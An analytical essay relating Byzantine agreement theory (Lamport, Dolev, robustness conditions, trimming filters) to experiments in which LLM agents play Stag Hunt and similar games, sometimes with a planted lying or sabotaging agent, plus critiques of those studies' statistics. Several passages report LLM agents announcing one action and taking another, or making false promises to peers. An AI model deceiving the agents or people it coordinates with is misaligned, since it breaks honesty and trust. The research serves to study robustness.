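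Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as binding while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. The payoff gaps are clear, but this explanation for them is less secure. When a Llama agent joined four Claude agents and announced first, its choices matched their announcements 55% of the time, while their choices matched its announcements 80% of the time, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Llama might just tend to order the cheap dish, but that doesn't fit every case either, since two Llama agents playing with three GPT agents earned 2.85 points more than the GPT agents did.

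An agent can also earn more than others without exploiting them. In El Farol, Claude's average lead over four Llama agents reached 8.51 points. The Llama agents mostly stayed home, which pays 0 whatever anyone else does, so Claude could go to the bar without lowering their payoffs.

These results matter for experiments with a planted liar because the agents assigned to be honest may break their word too. In one of El Mir and colleagues' line-ups, GPT-4o hunted hare before any betrayal in 8 of the 13 trials where it was an honest agent. If three honest agents each broke their word independently at GPT-5.2's Weakest Link rate of 15.3%, at least one would do so in 39% of rounds. With a planted liar as well, the guarantee of a protocol that tolerates only one agent breaking its word would not cover those rounds. A study that plants a liar should therefore report how often the other agents break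 their word, with and without the liar present.

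## Working out what any protocol could achieve

When a group of LLM agents fails to agree, the models may have reasoned badly, or the task may have been impossible for any agents. Around 1980, computer scientists began to work out when agreement is possible, while designing computers that keep working when some of their processors break. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) considers processors that must agree on a value such as the time. A broken processor can report different times to different processors, so that they compute different averages. The paper proves that three processors cannot tolerate one such fault, though engineers had generally assumed they could.

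Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, recast the processors as generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. In the terms used here, one agent is the sender. It sends a word to each of the others, which may then exchange messages about what they received. Each honest receiver finally settles on one word as the sender's. A protocol solves the problem if it guarantees two things, whatever the Byzantine agents do:

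- All honest receivers settle on the same word.
- If the sender is honest, they settle on the word it sent.

If every agent takes a turn as the sender, all the honest agents end up with the same list of words. They can then apply the same rule to the list, such as a majority vote, and will reach the same decision. The protocol doesn't have to reveal who lied. The list may contain any word for a Byzantine agent, as long as every honest agent has the same one.

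Lamport and colleagues assume that honest agents follow the protocol exactly and that every message arrives. They also assume that a receiver knows who sent each message and notices when an expected one is missing.

### Why three agents are too few

Suppose A is the sender, B and C are the receivers, and one of the three is Byzantine.

| Byzantine agent | What A sends | What B and C tell each other | What a solution requires |
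| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | "stag" to both | B truthfully reports "stag", C falsely reports "hare" | B settles on "stag" |
| B | "hare" to both | B falsely reports "stag", C truthfully reports "hare" | C settles on "hare" |
| A | "stag" to B, "hare" to C | both report truthfully | B and C settle on the same word |

When A is Byzantine, B receives "stag" from A and a report of "hare" from C. B receives the same messages when C is lying, so it must settle on "stag". C likewise receives the same messages as when B is lying, so it must settle on "hare". The two honest agents therefore disagree, so no protocol can meet all three requirements.

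More rounds of messages don't help, because a lying C can keep behaving exactly as an honest C would if A had sent it "hare". Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one are often wrong in this field, but the formal proof by Pease and colleagues allows for an unlimited number of rounds.

The same limit applies to larger groups. If six agents could tolerate two Byzantine ones, three agents could each simulate two of the six. One Byzantine agent among the three would control only two of the simulated agents, so the three could tolerate it, which is impossible. In general, n agents can tolerate f Byzantine ones only if n is at least 3f + 1. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit also holds for approximate agreement, such as when generals only need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

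### How four agents manage it

With four agents, the receivers can solve the problem by comparing the messages they received. In the first round, A sends its word to B, C and D. In the second, each receiver tells the other two what A sent it. Each then has three versions of A's word and accepts the majority version.

| Byzantine agent | Receiver | Directly from A | Relayed by the other two | Settles on |
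| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D, which relays "hare" | B | stag | stag (C), hare (D) | stag |
| | C | stag | stag (B), hare (D) | stag |
| A, which sends "hare" to D only | B | stag | stag (C), hare (D) | stag |
| | C | stag | stag (B), hare (D) | stag |
| | D | hare | stag (B), stag (C) | stag |

B and C receive the same words in both cases, so they can't tell whether A or D lied. They don't need to know, because the majority is "stag" either way. If A sends three different words, every receiver ends up with all three, finds no majority and uses the protocol's default.

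This takes nine messages for one sender. With two Byzantine agents among seven, a relay may also tell different agents different things, so each relay has to act as the sender in a smaller version of the same protocol. This takes three rounds and 156 messages for each sender. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong found protocols whose message counts grow much more slowly with the size of the group. They also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement with f Byzantine agents in fewer than f + 1 rounds, whatever the agents write in their messages. So if an experiment lets an adversary equivocate but allows only one round of messages, agreement can't be guaranteed, whichever models it uses.

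### What signatures and shared channels change

If no agent can forge another's signature, a group of three can tolerate one Byzantine agent. Suppose a Byzantine A signs "stag" for B and "hare" for C, and B and C forward the signed messages to each other. Both then hold two conflicting messages that only A could have signed, so both use the default. If instead A is honest and signs only "stag", a Byzantine C cannot forge a "hare" from A to show B. Lamport and colleagues extend this result to any number of Byzantine agents. The guarantee depends on every honest agent checking the signatures, which at least one agent in the July 2026 incident seems not to have done.

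Signatures help less when each agent starts with its own word and the group must adopt a word that an honest agent started with. Suppose two agents start with "stag" and two with "hare", and one pair is Byzantine but follows the protocol. The messages don't reveal which pair is Byzantine, so the group may adopt that pair's word. Honest agents must therefore be a majority. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) gives the requirement as n > 2f when messages are signed and arrive on time.

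Preventing equivocation also reduces the number of agents needed. If every agent hears the same words in the same round, the honest agents already have identical lists and don't have to relay anything. Three agents can then tolerate one Byzantine agent by taking the majority of their three words. The majority word is the one both honest agents sent if they agree, and otherwise a word that one of them sent.

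Most of the LLM experiments are closer to the broadcast case than to the generals' problem. In El Mir and colleagues' broadcast game and Berdoz and colleagues' number game, every agent receives the same message from the adversary, so the requirement of 3f + 1 agents for f adversaries doesn't apply. The largest share of adversaries in Berdoz and colleagues' game is four out of twelve agents. Tolerating four adversaries would take 13 agents under the 3f + 1 requirement but takes only nine under 2f + 1, so the classical limit would not explain a failure by the honest agents to agree.

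Berdoz and colleagues impose one condition that no protocol could guarantee. They count an agreement as valid only if an honest agent started with the agreed number. Suppose nine agents start with nine different numbers, and one of the agents is Byzantine but behaves honestly throughout. Whichever number the group adopts could be the Byzantine agent's. A group that picked one of the nine at random would reach an invalid agreement one time in nine, so an occasional invalid result wouldn't show that the models had made a mistake.

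As *uBFT* (2022) notes, some trusted part of the system must enforce a ban on equivocation. In the LLM experiments, that part is the program that delivers the messages. An attacker that controlled this program could show each agent a different transcript, and the stricter limits would apply again.

The number of agents required also depends on timing. The experiments' programs collect every agent's message before starting the next round, whereas an agent in a deployed system may not be able to tell a slow partner from a silent one. For replicated services with such delays, *uBFT* gives the requirement as 3f + 1. This falls to 2f + 1 if the system prevents equivocation and agents can prove a message's origin to others once they have verified it, as digital signatures allow. *Recipe* (2025) cites a 2012 proof by Clement and colleagues that reliable broadcast needs both features for this reduction.

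For a choice between two words, the requirements compare as follows.

| What the agents can rely on | What they must agree on | Agents needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages arrive on time | one sender's word, or an honest agent's starting word | 3f + 1 |
| Messages arrive on time, with signatures | one sender's word | any number |
| Messages arrive on time, with signatures | an honest agent's starting word | 2f + 1 |
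| Every agent hears the same words on time | an honest agent's starting word | 2f + 1 |
| Signatures and no equivocation, but unlimited delays | an honest agent's starting word | 3f + 1 |

### When agents cannot all hear each other

If some agents can communicate only through others, a Byzantine agent can alter the messages it passes on. The damage this can do depends on the graph's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would disconnect the rest. By convention, a complete graph, where every agent is linked to every other, has connectivity n − 1. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) proved that agreement is possible exactly when f, the number of Byzantine agents, is less than a third of all agents and less than half the connectivity.

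In a ring where A is linked to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A, A can reach C only through B or D. If A sends "stag", B relays it faithfully and D changes it to "hare", C can't tell which message A sent. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, gives a similar four-processor example and points out that knowing one of the two relays is lying wouldn't help. With a third separate route, C could go by the majority. In general, with at most f Byzantine agents, 2f + 1 separate routes are enough to get an honest sender's message through, because at most f of the routes can contain a Byzantine agent.

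The ring has a connectivity of 2, so it can't guarantee agreement if even one agent is Byzantine. The star has a connectivity of 1, so it can't either. Its agents could still agree if an outer agent lied and the hub relayed messages honestly, but a guarantee also has to hold when the hub lies. The complete graph of four agents has a connectivity of 3 and tolerates one Byzantine agent.

The ring does better if a Byzantine agent has to send the same message to both neighbours. D then can't tell C that A sent "hare" without A hearing the lie. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) shows that agreement then requires a connectivity of at least ⌊3f/2⌋ + 1 and at least 2f neighbours for every agent. With one Byzantine agent, both minimums are 2, which the ring just meets and the star doesn't. Signed messages would also let the ring reach agreement. According to Lamport and colleagues,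 they work as long as the honest agents can still reach each other through other honest agents, and removing any one member of a ring leaves the others connected.

All of these protocols rely on agents relaying what they hear. The agents in El Mir and colleagues' work send one word about their own intentions and relay nothing, so a ring of them lacks this protection even though the adversary can't equivocate.

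Dolev's connectivity condition is not necessary for consensus in networks where some links work in only one direction, as Tseng and Vaidya (2012) point out in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) nevertheless restates both of Dolev's conditions as if they were necessary in such networks. If an experimenter lets A read B's messages but doesn't let B read A's, failing the connectivity condition therefore doesn't show that a task is impossible.

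### Trimming extreme values

Relaying every message through several rounds takes a lot of communication. When the values are numbers, agents can instead use approximate agreement, repeating an update that gradually brings their numbers closer together. In each update, an agent collects the others' numbers, includes its own, discards the f highest and f lowest, and takes the average of the rest as its new number.

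Suppose seven agents report 1, 12, 14, 15, 15, 16 and 49, and the two Byzantine agents among them sent 1 and 49. The plain average is 17.43, which is above the honest range of 12 to 16. With f = 2, the filter removes 1, 12, 16 and 49, and the average of the remaining three numbers is 14.67.

The filter discards two honest agents' numbers here, but the result always stays within the range of the numbers honest agents sent. Any number the filter keeps has at least f others at or above it and at least f at or below it. If a Byzantine agent sent that number, Byzantine agents sent at most f − 1 of the others, so at least one honest agent's number lies on each side.

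Trimming also limits the damage from equivocation. Suppose both Byzantine agents send 1 to one honest agent and 49 to another. With trimming, the two honest agents move to 13.67 and 15.33, rather than the 10.57 and 24.29 they would reach without it. No other lies could push any two honest agents further apart, so the spread among honest agents falls from 4 to at most 1.67 in one round. Further rounds shrink it again, as long as each agent keeps applying the rule.

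Anand and Pappas note that if the agents choose whole numbers, agents less than 1 apart agree exactly. A Byzantine agent can still influence which number the group reaches by staying within the range of the honest agents' numbers, where the filter can't distinguish it from an honest agent. Anand and Pappas also stress that the theory shows only that a suitable algorithm exists. An LLM given the same numbers and asked to reach consensus may not follow that algorithm.

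### How many links trimming needs

Trimming can fail in a sparse network even when nobody lies. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent is linked to the other three in its group and to one agent in the other group. Everyone in the first group holds 10, and everyone in the second holds 20. With f = 1, each agent discards the one number from outside its group as an extreme, so the two groups' numbers never get closer. Trimming fails because no agent has enough links outside its own group, although the graph's connectivity is 4 and relaying would therefore tolerate one Byzantine agent.

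r-robustness measures this. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines a graph as r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The eight-agent graph is only 1-robust.

In 2013, Heath LeBlanc, Haotian Zhang, Xenofon Koutsoukos and Shreyas Sundaram worked out how robust a graph must be in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. Their filter is slightly less strict, since an agent discards up to f numbers above its own and up to f below it. They call an adversary "malicious" if it may send false numbers but must send the same one to all its neighbours, and "Byzantine" if it can send different numbers to different neighbours. They also distinguish a limit of f adversaries in the whole network from a limit of f among each honest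 agent's neighbours. The second limit may allow many more adversaries in total.

| Adversaries | Can they equivocate? | Condition for trimming to work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at most f in the network | no | the graph is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust |
| at most f among each honest agent's neighbours | no | (f + 1)-robustness is necessary, (2f + 1)-robustness is sufficient |
| at most f in the network | yes | the rest of the graph is (f + 1)-robust after the removal of any f agents |

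The condition in the first row is a stricter form of robustness. For any two non-overlapping groups, either every member of one group has at least f + 1 neighbours outside it, or the two groups together contain at least f + 1 members with that many neighbours outside their own group. This prevents the f adversaries from being the only agents with enough outside links. The last row is Anand and Pappas's condition for trimming against equivocating agents, restated in terms of robustness.

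The extra f in (2f + 1)-robustness compensates for links from adversaries. Lee and colleagues cite a result that removing up to k incoming links from each agent reduces a graph's robustness by at most k. If up to f of each honest agent's neighbours are adversaries, removing their links from a (2f + 1)-robust graph therefore leaves it at least (f + 1)-robust.

A complete graph of four agents is 2-robust, and so is the triangle left after removing any one of them, so trimming tolerates one adversary in the complete graph. The ring and the star are only 1-robust. In the ring, if A and B hold 10 while C and D hold 20, each agent discards the one neighbour that disagrees with it, and no agent changes its value. The table shows how many adversaries each graph can tolerate, wherever they are, when messages are unsigned.

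| Graph of four agents | Connectivity | Relaying, with equivocation | Relaying, without equivocation | Trimming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Star | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Faulty messages and faulty actions

El Mir and colleagues' broadcast game is well within these limits, with four agents, one saboteur and no equivocation. The group still can't succeed, because a protocol can clear up the confusion that a Byzantine agent's messages cause but can't make that agent hunt stag. When Agent 2 sent "stag" and hunted hare, the other three already agreed about what it had said, so relaying or signing messages could not have improved their agreement.

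Lamport and colleagues draw a similar distinction for a missile-defence system. A faulty radar may give meaningless readings, and a Byzantine agreement protocol only ensures that every processor uses the same reading, so they also recommend installing several radars. The equivalent in a stag hunt is a spare hunter, who lets the hunt succeed without the saboteur.

When a four-player hunt needs only three hunters, the three honest agents can succeed without the fourth if they all agree to hunt stag. They then get 30 points between them, compared with 3 if one of them hunts hare instead. In the unanimous game, agreement can only limit the loss, by letting the honest agents switch to hare together.

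These guarantees also hold only if honest agents act on what they have agreed. If an honest LLM agent settles on "stag" but then chooses hare, its action is a fault, and the hunt needs another spare hunter to make up for it.

### When agents have their own interests

The Byzantine generals problem assumes that loyal generals follow the protocol whether or not it is in their interest. In 2006, Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern dropped that assumption in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. They start with a game in which each player privately tells a trusted mediator what it knows, and the mediator privately recommends a move to each player. They then ask whether the players could get the same result by talking among themselves.

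Up to k players may collude for their own benefit, and up to t others, called faulty, may behave in any way. An equilibrium is (k, t)-robust if the colluders can't gain by deviating, whatever the faulty players do, and the faulty players can't make the others worse off. When there are enough players, they can replace the mediator by splitting their private information into pieces that reveal nothing separately. They compute the mediator's recommendations from these pieces, and each player learns only its own recommendation.

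How many players are needed depends on what else is available. The bounds below assume that players send messages in rounds and that every pair has a private channel.

| What the players have | Players needed | With k = 1 and t = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cheap talk alone | more than 3k + 3t | 7 |
| known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | more than 2k + 3t | 6 |
| a broadcast channel, allowing a tiny gain from deviating | more than 2k + 2t | 5 |
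| public-key cryptography and limited computing power, allowing a tiny gain | more than k + t | 3 |

If no players collude, the first bound becomes n > 3t, which is the limit for the Byzantine generals problem. In a 2008 follow-up, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern used results about Byzantine agreement to show that, in general, the first three bounds can't be lowered under the same conditions.

A punishment has to leave every deviator worse off than it would have been in the equilibrium. In the four-player Stag Hunt, the others can punish a self-interested defector by hunting hare, which leaves it with at most 3 points instead of 10. This threat has no effect on El Mir and colleagues' scripted saboteur, because a script doesn't respond to payoffs, so the saboteur counts towards t. The agents in Shi and colleagues' games that didn't act as they had announced had instructions to maximise their own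 outcomes, so they are closer to the players that k covers. A group that might contain both kinds of agent needs a protocol that allows for both.

The theorems only let players reproduce an equilibrium that was already robust with the mediator. In the unanimous Stag Hunt, everyone hunting stag is not a robust equilibrium, because one faulty player reduces the others from 10 points to 0. Halpern made the same point in 2008 with a bargaining game that is essentially a Stag Hunt. Each player gets 2 if everyone stays at the table, but if anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, but a single faulty player can reduce everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0 by leaving.

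When three of the four hunters are enough to catch the stag, everyone hunting stag is robust to one faulty player and one self-interested one. If the faulty player hunts hare, the honest agents still get 10 points, and a self-interested agent that also hunted hare would drop to 3. A mediator would add little, since the agents have no private information and can all see that hunting stag earns the most points. It would be useful if, for example, only some of them knew whether there was a stag to hunt.

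## Measuring the group before adding an adversary

An experimenter can blame an adversary only for failures beyond those of an honest group. With no saboteur, El Mir and colleagues' four agents all chose stag in 77% of rounds, and individual agents chose it 89% of the time. If adding a liar lowered the honest agents' rate of choosing stag to 50%, the liar would account for 39 points of the 50-point shortfall from full cooperation, and the group's ordinary failures would account for the other 11.

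Honest groups can also get worse over time. In the same trials, the share of stag choices fell from 98% in the first round to 85% in the fifth. An experimenter who added a liar and compared only the first and last rounds would blame the liar for this decline too. Comparing each round with the same round in an honest group is safer.

Both groups also need the same prompt. El Mir and colleagues tested three versions of the wording, and every agent could see every message in all of them. The group cooperation rate was 70% when they told every agent that it could see all four players' words, 100% when they left out the number of players, and 77% in the remaining version. The gap between 70% and 77% could easily be chance, but the gap between 77% and 100% probably isn't. Researchers who change the wording when they add the liar could mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the lie.

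### What each measure hides

Experiments on coordination mostly report some of these five measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group cooperation rate | rounds in which every player hunts stag | how close the other rounds came to success |
| Honest cooperation rate | honest agents' choices that are stag | whether the same agents always cooperate |
| Average payoff | points per honest agent per round | whether the points came from stag or hare |
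| Consensus rate | trials in which all honest agents end with the same value | which value they chose, and why other trials failed |
| Time to decision | rounds until the group decides | groups that never decide |

El Mir and colleagues' agents hunted stag 89% of the time. If each agent had chosen independently at that rate, all four would have hunted stag in only 63% of rounds. They did so in 77%, so the choices of hare must have clustered in the same rounds. In the 23% of rounds that failed, about half of the agents hunted hare.

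Payoffs are harder to interpret. With a saboteur in the unanimous game, only hare earns points, so the group's average payoff rises as its honest cooperation rate falls. Even without a saboteur, an average of 3 points could come from a group that always hunts hare, or from one that succeeds in 24% of rounds and fails in the rest because a single agent hunts hare.

Average time to decision can be misleading if it leaves out trials that never end in agreement. Suppose one group agrees after four rounds in half its trials and never agrees in the rest, while another group always agrees after eight rounds. Averaging only the completed trials makes the first group look twice as fast. The experimenter should report the number of unfinished trials alongside the average, especially since some honest groups in Berdoz and colleagues' number game fail to agree.

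### What one word changes

In Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player Stag Hunt, one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models and from 52.2% to 100% in groups of two same-family pairs. The paired groups cooperated more without messages, which fits the idea that similar models tend to choose alike. The paired groups' average total over three rounds rose from 17.9 points without messages to the maximum of 30 with them. In rounds where agents cooperated, 73% of the messages were the word "stag".

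The effect is large, but the paper doesn't report the number of Stag Hunt trials or define "cooperation", which could mean individual choices or unanimous rounds. The payoffs are consistent with either meaning. If 52.2% of individual choices were stag, a total of 17.9 points implies that all four agents chose stag in about 45% of rounds.

The communication prompt also told each agent to send a message that would "help you coordinate with others", while the prompt for silent games did not. Agents in the communication games reasoned twice per round, once before choosing a word and once before acting. To separate the effect of the messages from these differences, an experimenter could have agents write a word under the same instructions but not deliver it to the other agents.

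Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a public goods game with punishment. Each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The program multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. With a multiplier of 1.6, a contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to its contributor, so each player gains by keeping its tokens. Players can then spend one token to take three away from another player.

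| Multiplier | Messages | Contribution rate | Average total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | no | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | no | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | yes | 100% | 480.0 |

Messages raised contributions at both multipliers, but lowered the total payoff at 1.6. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. At 4.0, contributors get each token back in full, so they have little reason to break a promise.

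The fall in payoff may not be real, because the groups seem to have played different numbers of rounds. When everyone contributes everything at a multiplier of 4.0, each player earns 80 tokens a round. The rules list ten rounds, which would give 800 tokens, but players in the groups with messages earned 480, the total for six rounds. The silent groups must have played more than six rounds, because if they contributed 55% of their tokens, each player could have earned at most 318 in six rounds, well short of the 457.9 reported. If the groups at 1.6 also played six rounds with messages and ten without, messages raised the payoff per round from 18.4 to 21.3.

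### Steadier choices

The cooperation rates don't show whether individual agents keep changing their choices, so Lorè and colleagues measured switching, or how often an agent changes its action from one round to the next.

The experiment consisted of 19,200 two-player games of ten rounds each, using four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The pairs played the Stag Hunt, the prisoner's dilemma, Snowdrift (where each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other) and Harmony (where cooperating earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does). The prompts presented each game in six ways, for example as a business or team interaction. In half of the games, each player sent the other a one-sentence message before each choice.

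Messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 became steadier and five less steady, while the other 20 showed no clear change.

Much of the average comes from strange behaviour in the silent games. An agent that chose at random with fixed odds would switch at most half the time on average, but 91.5% of agents running on Qwen and 83.2% of those running on Granite switched after every round. They did this even in Harmony, where alternating could only lower their scores. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last action would explain the pattern, but they didn't vary how the prompt presents earlier rounds to test this.

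The results for the Stag Hunt show how much the benefit depended on the model.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Stag choices without messages | Stag choices with messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.3% | 10.1% | 47.9% | 92.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 80.5% | 14.7% | 57.2% | 85.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7% | 11.5% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 25.1% | 24.6% | 86.5% | 86.2% |

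Gemma and Falcon already chose stag most of the time, so messages had little room to increase cooperation. Choosing stag also takes less trust here than in Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player game. With Lorè and colleagues' payoffs, stag is the better choice if the partner joins with a probability above one third, compared with about 0.67 for each partner in the four-player game.

A low switching rate isn't always good. An agent that always hunts hare switches as rarely as one that always hunts stag, and so does an agent that keeps hunting stag alongside a saboteur.

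With 96 comparisons, about five would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if messages had no effect. Lorè and colleagues applied a correction meant to limit false positives to 5% of the significant results, so about four of the 76 clear changes might still be false positives. But the five reversals, two of them in the Stag Hunt, all came from Gemma or Falcon in the social and team framings, and this clustering suggests that at least some are real.

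An earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), tested the same four models in the prisoner's dilemma. It measured how far the average cooperation rate strayed from a smooth curve over ten rounds. Messages made this average steadier in 17 of 24 combinations of model and framing. In networks of 50 agents, full sentences either helped or made no clear difference, while single words made play less steady in three of 12 combinations of model and network and steadier in two. The evidence is weak because each combination had only ten networks, but it is a reason not to assume that one-word and full-sentence messages have the same effect.

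### Whether the content of a message matters

A message might steady an agent because of its content, because the prompt attributes it to the partner, or because any extra text makes the model more decisive. To separate these explanations, Lorè and colleagues replayed choices from games with messages, changing only the latest message, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each action.

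If an agent would choose stag with probability p in one round and p′ in the next, the chance that its two choices differ is

p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′ = (p′ − p)² + p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′).

The term (p′ − p)² on the right measures how much the agent's preference drifts between rounds, and the other terms measure how undecided it is within each round. An agent with a probability of 0.5 in both rounds has a 50% chance of switching, all due to indecision. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the chance of switching is 82%, and drift contributes 64 percentage points of that.

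The table shows how much each kind of text reduced expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. The irrelevant text consisted of statements such as "The sky is blue." A negative number means that the text increased expected switching.

| Latest text | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner's actual message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Partner's message, presented as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
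| Irrelevant text, with no sender | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, presented as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

When the prompt attributed the text to the partner, real messages produced steadier choices than irrelevant text in all four models, by 5 to 21 points. Part of this gap arose because the irrelevant text made choices less steady, since a partner that talks about the sky before a joint decision might seem unreliable. Compared with no message, a real message clearly helped only Qwen and Falcon.

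Irrelevant text with no sender steadied Falcon about as much as the partner's message did, so the message's content may have contributed little. Irrelevant text also steadied Qwen, but almost entirely by making it more decided within each round. The partner's message reduced Qwen's drift between rounds by 4.2 points, compared with 1.0 for the irrelevant text. The sender's identity mattered too, because the partner's words had only a third of their effect when the prompt presented them as Qwen's own.

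Granite is the most puzzling case because messages reduced its switching by 73.5 points across whole games, but the latest message made almost no difference in the replay. The reduction may have come from earlier messages or from the agent's own announcements, which remain in its history. All the replayed choices came from games where the agents had been talking, so the replay doesn't show what one message would do in a previously silent game.

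Lorè and colleagues also varied what the partner had just done. They gave each model a standard message announcing either cooperative or selfish intentions, after a round in which the partner had or had not chosen the mutually beneficial action. For Gemma, the selfish message increased expected switching by 11.9 points relative to the cooperative one if the partner had chosen that action, and reduced it by 24.3 points if the partner had not. Models that respond this way do not take messages entirely at face value, which could help them once they have seen how a liar acts.

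An experiment with a planted liar could use the same controls. If honest agents still hunt stag after the experimenter replaces the liar's "stag" with an irrelevant word, the false promise probably isn't persuading them.

### When talking doesn't help

Messages can also make coordination worse. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Each agent's prompt assigned it a cooperative or selfish personality but didn't reveal the other agent's. In one game, the Battle of the Sexes, two players prefer different options but get nothing unless they choose the same one. When they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7.

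Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching a moderate share of the time. With messages, they improved only slightly. Llama agents improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. This may be because agents can exchange messages without settling who should give way. If both insist on their own favourite, or both offer to accept the other's, they still fail to match.

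In the prisoner's dilemma, messages generally improved Llama's results in Arabic and English but worsened them in Vietnamese, while GPT-4o did slightly worse with messages in all three languages. These results don't support the paper's broad conclusion that communication fosters cooperation in this game. Selfish personalities tended to produce worse outcomes, particularly in English and Vietnamese when the agents could talk. Each configuration had only ten runs, and the results for the Battle of the Sexes have wide confidence intervals.

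Personality also matters in the Stag Hunt. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) paired a cooperative GPT-4o agent with a selfish one. In single-round games, messages in English reduced cooperation compared with silence. Random numbers inserted by the program didn't have the same effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. In ten-round games, English messages produced more cooperation in the final round than silence did. In the paper's version of the game, a player who hunts hare earns 3 points if the other hunts stag and 2 otherwise, so a selfish agent has a reason to promise stag falsely. That reason is weaker in a repeated game, where the other agent can respond to a broken promise.

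### How much twenty trials can show

El Mir and colleagues ran 20 trials of each condition and report some results as "0 ± 0". They calculated these margins with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much their average varies. If every observed result is zero, every new sample contains only zeros, so the margin is zero.

For groups with a constant saboteur, "0 ± 0" is correct because success is impossible. But El Mir and colleagues also report "0 ± 0" for an honest group in a star network, which could have succeeded but didn't, so the bootstrap overstates the certainty there.

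The Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating proportions, gives a more realistic range. After no successes in n trials, the upper end of its 95% range is 1.96²/(n + 1.96²), which is 16% for 20 trials. 20 failures don't rule out a true success rate of 10%, because a group with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. By the same calculation, 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%.

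Counting rounds instead of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Twenty trials of five rounds contain 100 rounds. If these were independent, 100 failures would put the upper limit on the success rate at 3.7%. But the agents read the history before every choice, so a failure in one round can cause a failure in the next. The four agents' choices within a round aren't independent either, because they all respond to the same messages.

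If the 100 rounds were independent, the honest baseline of 77% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. El Mir and colleagues report 13, which suggests that they resampled whole trials. Their 100 rounds therefore contain about as much information as 40 independent ones. Lorè and colleagues resampled whole games, and they ran 100 games for each combination of model, game, framing and message condition.

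Narrower margins require many more trials. Reducing the baseline's margin from 13 points to 5 would take about 135 trials. An experimenter would need more than 70 trials without a success to put the upper limit on a success rate below 5%, which is about 3,000 model calls at 40 calls per trial.

More trials help only if they differ. Lorè and Heydari repeated some of their games at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output. All 100 runs of a condition came out the same, so they amount to a single observation. The bootstrap interval for one result ran from 0.5236 to 0.5236.

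El Mir and colleagues also used temperature 0 and gave each model the same player number in every trial. Their honest trials therefore began with identical prompts and differed only because of small variations in how the providers' systems processed the calls. Repeating such trials can precisely estimate the result for one line-up and one prompt, but can't show how the group would behave with different wording. Since small changes in wording moved their baseline between 70% and 100%, 20 trials with each of five prompts would be more informative than 100 trials with one.

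## Adding a lying agent to the Stag Hunt

In El Mir and colleagues' experiment, one agent always sabotaged the hunt, so it could never succeed. The experiment could therefore show only how the other three agents responded to the betrayal. Some models gave up on the stag immediately and took the guaranteed 3 points, while others kept hunting it and earned almost nothing.

### How the experiment worked

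The study dates from June 2026 and appeared at NETYS, a conference on networked systems. It tests six models from different families in three cohorts of four. Mixtral 8x22B is always Agent 1 and Qwen2.5-72B is always Agent 2. The other two agents are Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 in the first cohort, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in 2026 and the other five models in 2024.

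Each line-up played 20 trials in each of 12 conditions, for a total of 720 five-round trials across all line-ups. Four conditions use broadcast and differ only in their saboteurs: none, one that always hunts hare, two that always hunt hare, or one that hunts hare half the time. The other eight vary the network or what the agents know about it.

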